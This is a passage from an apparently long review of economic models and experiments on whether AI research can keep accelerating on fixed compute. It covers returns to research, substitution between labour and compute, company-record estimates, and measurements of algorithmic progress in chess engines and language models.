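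The change matters even more when σ is below 1. If δ is 1, labour and experiments grow together, so neither runs short and the ceiling disappears. If δ is between 0 and 1, labour outgrows the supply of experiments, and research effort eventually grows only as fast as that supply. Progress then keeps accelerating only if r × δ is above 1. The exact value of σ affects how soon experiments become the limit and how fast progress is by then, but not whether progress can keep accelerating.

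The dispute over near-frontier experiments can be expressed as a disagreement about the value of δ. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, δ could be close to 1. If they learn only from runs that use a fixed fraction of the laboratory's chips, δ is 0 and the ceiling does not change.

### Automating research one task at a time

All of these models start at the point where AI already does all the research. Davidson's earlier *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers the years before that. He built on Cotra's estimates of the training compute needed with 2020 methods. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

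His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times more effective compute. A simple calculation that assumed growing investment but no help from AI gave about eight years. A fuller model, in which AI gradually takes over research and other work, gave about five years with his preferred values. Across many simulations of the model, the median was about three years, and a tenth of them gave less than ten months.

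Automation speeds up research in this model because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI does a share x of the tasks, and can do unlimited amounts of them, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well one task can replace another. Davidson's value of ⅔ gives an exponent of 3, so the maximum increase is 8-fold when AI does half the tasks and 1,000-fold when it does 90%. Experimental compute counts as additional tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking.

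Davidson assumed that software efficiency for human-level AI was doubling only every two and a half years. Later estimates of the doubling time for language models are around eight months. In his simple calculation, better software accounted for at most about a third of the growth in effective compute, and hardware and spending accounted for the rest. Forethought later modeled what software improvements could do by themselves.

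*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same kind of task model to correct a weakness of the basic equation. The equation represents research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

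An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it has mastered, but research is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, defined in the same way as r, and both have to be above 1.

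For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 a year, in logarithmic units, by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Given how the tasks in METR's tests vary in length, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45 after excluding the part of this trend due to growing compute and allowing for how poorly tasks substitute for one another.

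In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, which suggests that AI's growing range of skills is less of an obstacle than the cost of running it.

The model leaves out experimental compute. Including it would mean multiplying the central efficiency estimate of 1.07 by labour's share, and the result would be less than 1 if that share were below about 0.93. With the equal shares that Davidson and Houlden assume, it would be close to ½. The 49% figure therefore applies to a case in which AI labour has all the experiments it needs.

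### Following the loop all the way round

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to avoid committing to one formula for labour and compute. They describe AI research as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They ask how strongly each quantity responds to the one before it, and multiply the three responses to get the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips or people.

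The Epoch Capabilities Index rates the capability of AI models on a single scale. Making algorithms three times more efficient raises a model's score by about seven points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1. For AI progress to sustain itself through a loop in which more capable models add to research effort, a seven-point gain must therefore triple that effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

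Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score has actually raised productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true gain is probably smaller, since people tend to overstate such effects. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, so the average over this period may understate how strong the feedback loop is now.

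The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same algorithmic progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold.

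Even a loop that passes the threshold may speed up progress only temporarily. AI is likely to be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Once the parts of a training run that it can improve take almost no time, further progress depends on the remaining parts, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. AI could also improve much more at optimising algorithms than at other work, where progress may depend on data that is harder to get.

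Cunningham and colleagues also consider algorithms that help only at large scale. In an extreme version, with suitable units, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no further gain until someone builds a larger cluster, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would accumulate methods they could not use. But researchers may have found large-scale methods in the past because rapid growth in compute led them to look there. If the stock of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that suit the hardware they had, as many university laboratories do now.

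### Values the models cannot supply

In economic models of AI research, whether progress needs large compute depends on the returns to research, labour's share and how it changes as labour becomes abundant, how much software improvements reduce the compute an experiment needs, which tasks still need people, and how much further software can improve. The models also rule out some combinations of claims. For example, if labour and compute are poor substitutes and the supply of useful experiments is fixed, software progress on fixed hardware cannot keep accelerating.

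But the values have to come from elsewhere, and many central estimates are so close to a threshold that a modest correction would reverse the conclusion. The rate of software progress has the largest effect. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

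More precise historical data would still leave σ uncertain, because no laboratory has ever had thousands of times more research labour per chip than today. The most direct test would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and suggest using AI labour to make it cheaper. They add that it would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

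## Statistical estimates from the records of AI companies

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on researchers and how much on compute for experiments. If one can easily replace the other, a fall in the price of compute should shift spending strongly towards it. If not, companies have to buy the two in roughly fixed proportions, whatever they cost. Past budgets are therefore evidence about the elasticity of substitution, σ. Forethought had to rely on studies of factories for its estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the records of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

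### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company gets the research it wants at the lowest cost. Combined with the constant-elasticity formula, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is experimental compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute (not the returns to research). When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ% more compute per employee. The table shows what the equation predicts if the price of compute falls by 90% and wages stay the same.

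| σ | Compute per employee | Spending on compute per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | about a third |
| 0 | unchanged | a tenth |

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. It was based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the model included a separate constant for each company so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result. A σ of 2.58 would make labour and compute strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not limit how far research effort could grow.

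### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its experimental compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This measure is appropriate if researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models. Smaller experiments may be enough, but if the necessary size stays at a fixed fraction of the frontier, such as a thousandth, the estimate of σ doesn't change.

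With this way of counting, the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company comes to use 100 times as much of it per employee. Compute use per employee has risen by a larger factor than the price fell, which implies a σ of 2. But suppose frontier training runs also grew 1,000-fold over those years. An experiment of frontier size now costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen by a smaller factor than their price rose, which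 implies a σ of 0.5.

The answer depends on whether the experiments researchers need grow as frontier models do. If they do, experiments have become more expensive over the past decade, and companies have kept paying for them as if nothing else could take their place.

The records are a weak basis for the estimate near zero, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data. The estimate therefore depends entirely on headcount, which did not fall noticeably when labour became relatively expensive, after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true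 ratio changed much.

In an earlier online version of the paper, they said they would pick the frontier version of the equation if they had to choose. They argued that if the simpler equation were right, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ. They called this logic "far from airtight", and it is especially weak with these data because their figure for experimental compute is training compute divided by three. Adding training compute therefore puts the same numbers on both sides of the equation, which would normally change the estimate even if the simpler equation were right. The later paper says it is not obvious which version of the equation is correct.

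### Weak data and the authors' replies

The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. The best wage data come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute they used rental rates, guessing which chips each company had in which year. They repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

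| Sample or method | σ, counting all compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only wage differences that follow local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, the estimate of 0.89 falls on the other side of the threshold, below 1, which means research effort has a ceiling. If labour and compute have equal weight, that ceiling is about 300 times today's effort, so compute would become a serious limit only late in an explosion.

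Readers of the online version raised several objections. One calculated that the method valued OpenAI's research compute at only about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that a constant error would not affect σ, because the equation depends on proportional changes. An error that varied with the price of labour relative to compute would matter. He agreed that the gap should make people less certain of the results. Epoch AI also estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Not all the rest went to experiments, but the split is still far from the assumed ratio of one to three.

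Another reader doubted that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips, and guessed that doubling the number of researchers at Anthropic would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, although the company spends more on chips. Whitfill and Wu replied that companies may face extra costs when they hire quickly or get discounts when they buy chips in bulk, and that either could bias the estimate. They also accepted that σ may change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

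A third objection was that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and also increases the number of AI researchers. If both inputs grow together, an explosion is possible even with σ below 1, as the models in the previous section also show. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this holds when counting all compute. When counting only frontier experiments, the gain cancels out, because better algorithms increase the effective size of the frontier model as much as that of the experiments. The reader answered that a company could stop enlarging its models for a time and study models of a fixed capability, using less and less compute. Whitfill and Wu said they needed to think more about that.

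The estimates are also hard to extend from human to AI labour. The paper treats all workers as alike, and the companies could hire more people but not people who think ten times as fast. Such fast thinkers might replace experiments more easily than extra staff can. Compute also grew relative to staff over the decade in the records, whereas adding AI researchers would reduce the compute available per researcher.

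Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's earlier findings "inconclusive". Forecasters still have to pick a value for how well research tasks substitute for one another. Tadepalli cites the estimates alongside others and uses a range from 0 to 0.83, which excludes the result of 2.58.

### Returns to research after allowing for compute

Later in 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the other main unknown, the returns to research (r). They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli reports that this gave an r of 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Taken alone, these estimates are evidence for acceleration.

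Ho and Whitfill pointed out that paper counts miss work borrowed from other fields. For example, transformers use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. So they made another estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

r = growth of software efficiency / (compute's share × growth of compute + labour's share × growth of staff)

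= 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The growth rates are in logarithmic units. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. To estimate the shares of spending that went to compute and staff, Ho and Whitfill started with OpenAI's 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research compute, raised it to about 75%. They used the midpoint of 67%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models, which agrees with that midpoint.

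In the Cobb–Douglas case, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share is above 1. With a share of one third, the product is below 1 for every estimate of r.

| Basis of the estimate | r | r × labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | 0.32 |

This result is strong support for the compute-centred view because it doesn't assume that labour and compute are poor substitutes. But the calculation would still give a value slightly above 1 for 3.21, the top of the range for language models. It also assumes that better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need.

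Another weakness is that the shares measure the value of each input only if companies spend their money in the best way. If the reader's guess about Anthropic's researchers and chips were right, labour's share would be about 0.7, and the central estimate for language models would be about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill noted that counting academic research would probably raise r, because staff and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in companies. They concluded that researchers had already got most of what they could from existing data.

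### Trials with assigned budgets

Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed an experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the accounts suggest. A second experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would help show whether experiments have to grow as frontier training runs do. They also wanted to measure how much software progress comes from better data. They warned that few organisations have enough compute to test methods at the scale of a frontier training run. Whitfill and Wu had also planned randomised trials to measure σ.

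Nobody appears to have published a trial with randomly assigned budgets for AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted from companies, and noted that it would be expensive. They also found no public figures on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI systems. Without those figures, nobody can properly repeat the 2025 estimates for years in which AI does much of the research.

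*RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten AI agents a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model. The amount of compute an agent used had almost no correlation with progress on benchmarks (−0.01) and a weak negative correlation with people's ratings of the models (−0.21). An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each.

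*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found the opposite pattern in 312 runs of the same coding agent on the same model. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. Large differences in skill between agents could hide the effect of compute, which would explain why the results differ. But in both tests the agents chose how much of their budget to use, and an agent may continue for longer because its search is going well. Assigning budgets at random would avoid this problem.

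METR (2026) instead proposes comparing people and AI agents by how much improvement they achieve for a given total cost, including labour, AI use and experiments. Its test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. Comparing by cost puts labour, AI use and experiments on a common scale, but it does not yet show how far one can replace another.

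### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If compute is the main limit on AI progress, slower growth in compute should soon slow improvements in what AI can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured AI capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time.

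Their model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Researchers, human or AI, do not appear in the equation, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained each family with largely the same methods. They got about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

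With Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.95 for r and compute growing 3.7-fold a year, the formula gives a horizon that doubles about every seven months, the same rate METR had found for 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halved, each doubling would take about 14 months.

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They compared this with a future in which the old trend continues:

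- AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. More of the progress it needs falls in the period of slow growth.
- If each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

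They also tried adding human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation gives labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had given to compute, and swapping the weights would bring the result closer to 50%. The calculation also assumes that staff grow only 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't show what a sudden abundance of AI researchers would do.

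The past data cannot confirm the assumption about compute. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew exponentially, but so did the number of researchers, and a model with labour as the only input could fit the same trend. Companies tend to slow hiring and chip purchases together when money runs short, so a joint slowdown would not show which input drove the trend. The model that relies on the compute assumption would fail if compute growth slowed and the horizon kept growing at its old rate, or if the horizon's growth sped up without a matching rise in compute growth.

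There are already signs that progress has sped up without a matching increase in the growth of compute. Tadepalli reports that on METR's updated tests the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on, about one and a half times as fast. For the model to explain the faster rate, compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year instead of a little over fourfold, while Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI was about fourfold. The faster pace could still be a temporary gain from training models to reason at length. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled within a year would be harder to reconcile with the model, unless the growth of research compute there has sped up as well. The predicted slowdown has not yet begun. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year.

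## Experiments that separate better algorithms from more compute

In company records, methods and chips improve together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed, for instance by running new software on an old machine or old software on a new one.

### Chess programs and a network from 1989

Chess suits this kind of test because ratings measure strength precisely and many old programs still run. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blogger called hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, until it played no better than Kasparov did in 1997. A desktop PC from 1994 seemed fast enough to run it at that speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised the date to 1997, using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov that year,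 and PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006. Home computers of 1997 were therefore fast enough, but nobody had yet written the software. The test somewhat overstates what the old machines could do, because hippke did not reduce the memory to what they had.

Hippke then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a current Stockfish on a modern computer, so the gap was too wide to measure. Hippke could measure the gap between two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while a good home processor had become only 8 times faster. Faster hardware closed 30% to 50% of the gap in rating, depending on the rating list used, and the rest came from better software. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less.

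The gap between old and new chess programs narrowed on the oldest, slowest machines. On a 1990s PC, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level, although programs like it can beat Stockfish 8 on modern machines.

These tests show how well modern knowledge would have worked on old computers, but not whether anyone could have acquired that knowledge on them. For example, Stockfish's developers check a change by playing thousands of very fast games, which takes far more computing than playing a match.

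In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a small neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on the workstation used in 1989. The original images are probably lost, so he made a substitute set from a similar collection.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 |
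| Methods of 1989, seven times as much data | 54 |
| Modern training methods, original amount of data | 32 |
| Modern methods and more data | 24 |

The modern methods nearly quadrupled the training time, so they would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. After that, Karpathy found no more easy gains. Many later inventions help only much larger networks, and a tiny transformer could not match the older type of network. He concluded that a researcher in 1989 with modern methods would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

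### Measuring progress in language models

For language models, researchers usually compare the training compute that models from different years needed to reach the same capability. They either pick a capability level and plot the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, or fit an equation to many models at once.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues used an equation and data on several hundred language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is nearly threefold a year, the usual source of the threefold figure, and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the falling price of running open models at a fixed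 level of performance, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about threefold a year. That measures the efficiency of running models, which need not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them.

Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), estimated that the compute needed to reach an already known capability falls about 60-fold a year. In February 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, made a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from training after the main run, with an 80% chance that the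 true figure is between 2 and 50.

The ranges are wide because there is little data. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Developers who catch up may also rely on distillation, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the original model. Ho's fitted equation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other, and Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

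Ho also found the high rates hard to reconcile with the changes developers had made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would have made methods about a million times more efficient. Yet both models are transformers, with fairly few differences between them.

### Putting the old components back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

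| Improvement | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A modern method of adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of marking the position of words | 1.44 times |
| A newer response function for the artificial neurons | 1.17 times |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 times |

The gains overlapped. When the team undid four changes together, the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold loss, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compared this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Even measured from the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, all the tested changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts"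 models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76.

The team then looked for the missing factor in scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. They trained both kinds at many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and plotted the error against the training compute C. After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, they got

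transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's error falls faster. At equal error, its compute saving grows with compute C roughly as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase.

| Compute used to train the LSTM (FLOP) | Approximate saving from a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 times |
| 10^17 | 14 times |
| 10^19 | 50 times |
| 10^22 | 340 times |

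A transformer built with 2017 components had nearly the same scaling exponent as the modern one, 0.089, so the later components reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested.

The other change that depended on scale was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any added compute on a larger model. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the data about 3.5 times larger. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow about equally, which here means a factor of ten each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching to the newer rule from the published formulas, without training any models. They got a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023,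 and the same formula gives about twice that at 10^23 FLOP.

At the 2023 level, their extrapolated total is 3,360 times:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 times from switching to Chinchilla's rule
- 2.6 times from everything else they counted

That gain amounts to nearly twelve doublings of efficiency, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of them. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for ten years of hardware.

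Most of this is extrapolated. Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of the paper because its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and it projected the results as far as 10^23. In the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Few people have studied how best to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the exponents, so the finding about scale is more reliable than the total.

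Scale dependence also makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year without any new discovery, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers if the saving from mixture-of-experts is constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to later research in which that saving is larger and grows with compute. If so, the paper may understate how much progress depends on scale.

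### Progress at a fixed small scale

Two experiments from 2026 used only small amounts of compute, and both found slow progress. One of them, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, which holds the data and the target error fixed. It found that the compute needed to reach that error had fallen by a factor of 1.6 a year from the 2019 baseline, or about 30-fold in seven years. The speedrun's founder has warned that some of the winning tricks may work only at that small scale.

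The most recent of these measurements, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), also varied the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newest recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same score, and the newest data needed 12 times less. This supports Beren Millidge's argument from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data explain much of what people call algorithmic progress.

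Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold saving in compute, but the newest recipe and data together saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so the gains overlapped here too. The newer data were also mostly better selections from the same web scrape, and better selection can bring only limited gains.

Patel and Han doubt that their result holds for the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that research on model design has been valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible. Without some of these inventions, a large run would become unstable or run out of chip memory. Experiments with small models can't show this benefit, because small models would train without the inventions.

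The figures range from 1.6 to 10 times a year partly because they measure different things. The high figures describe developers whose compute was growing, and they include gains from training models to reason and from training them on the output of stronger models. The low figures describe what someone with a small, fixed amount of compute gained from public research.

### A method that fails the small test

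A valuable method can escape notice. For example, a hypothetical method might break even at 10^18 FLOP of training compute, with a saving that grows with the fourth root of that compute.

| Compute the old method uses (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs for the same result |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10 times as much |
| 10^16 | 3.2 times as much |
| 10^18 | the same |
| 10^22 | a tenth |
| 10^26 | a hundredth |

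A team that tests the method only at 10^16 FLOP will see a disadvantage and reject it, although it would save 99% of the compute in a frontier training run. A team that tests it at both 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP can see the disadvantage shrinking and may guess that the trend will continue.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make such improvements harder to discover as well as less useful. Their own experiment is partial evidence against this, because it detected the transformer's steeper curve in three days on eight V100s, GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2017. But they knew in advance which design to compare. Without that hindsight, a team would have to measure trends for every idea that looks bad in a small test, and most of those ideas are in fact bad.

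Small trials can also give the wrong trend. Kaplan's rule came from such trials, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable mistakes, such as leaving some of the weights out of the count. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Some methods may show no trend in small models. Developers teach a model to reason by rewarding its successful attempts at a problem, so they can't train a model this way if it never succeeds. Forethought thinks this training probably works much better in large models, but knows of no experiment that cleanly measures the effect of model size. A small laboratory can still come up with such a method, but someone has to try it on a large model to learn that it works.

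If the supply of chips stopped growing, the saving from each known method would stop rising, and further gains would need new discoveries. Ho infers that economic models have overstated the returns to research, because they count gains from running existing methods at larger scale as gains from research. He puts the chance of a five-order-of-magnitude gain from software in one year at about 15%, within Forethought's range of 10% to 40%.

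Forethought also considers an argument in the other direction, that each increase in compute makes new methods worth using and researchers have had little time to explore the newest ones. If AI researchers arrived after a large increase in compute, they might find many good ideas that nobody could have tested before. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to what they could do with a fixed but very large stock of chips.

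### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much compute algorithmic research uses. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in the main stage of training for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the experiments the paper reported, and noted the hardware.

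| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the reported experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common pieces | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | Simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces the movement of data inside a chip | 6 × 10^20 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | negligible |

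One H100 at full speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, and showing this doesn't require a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have exceeded various compute limits. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

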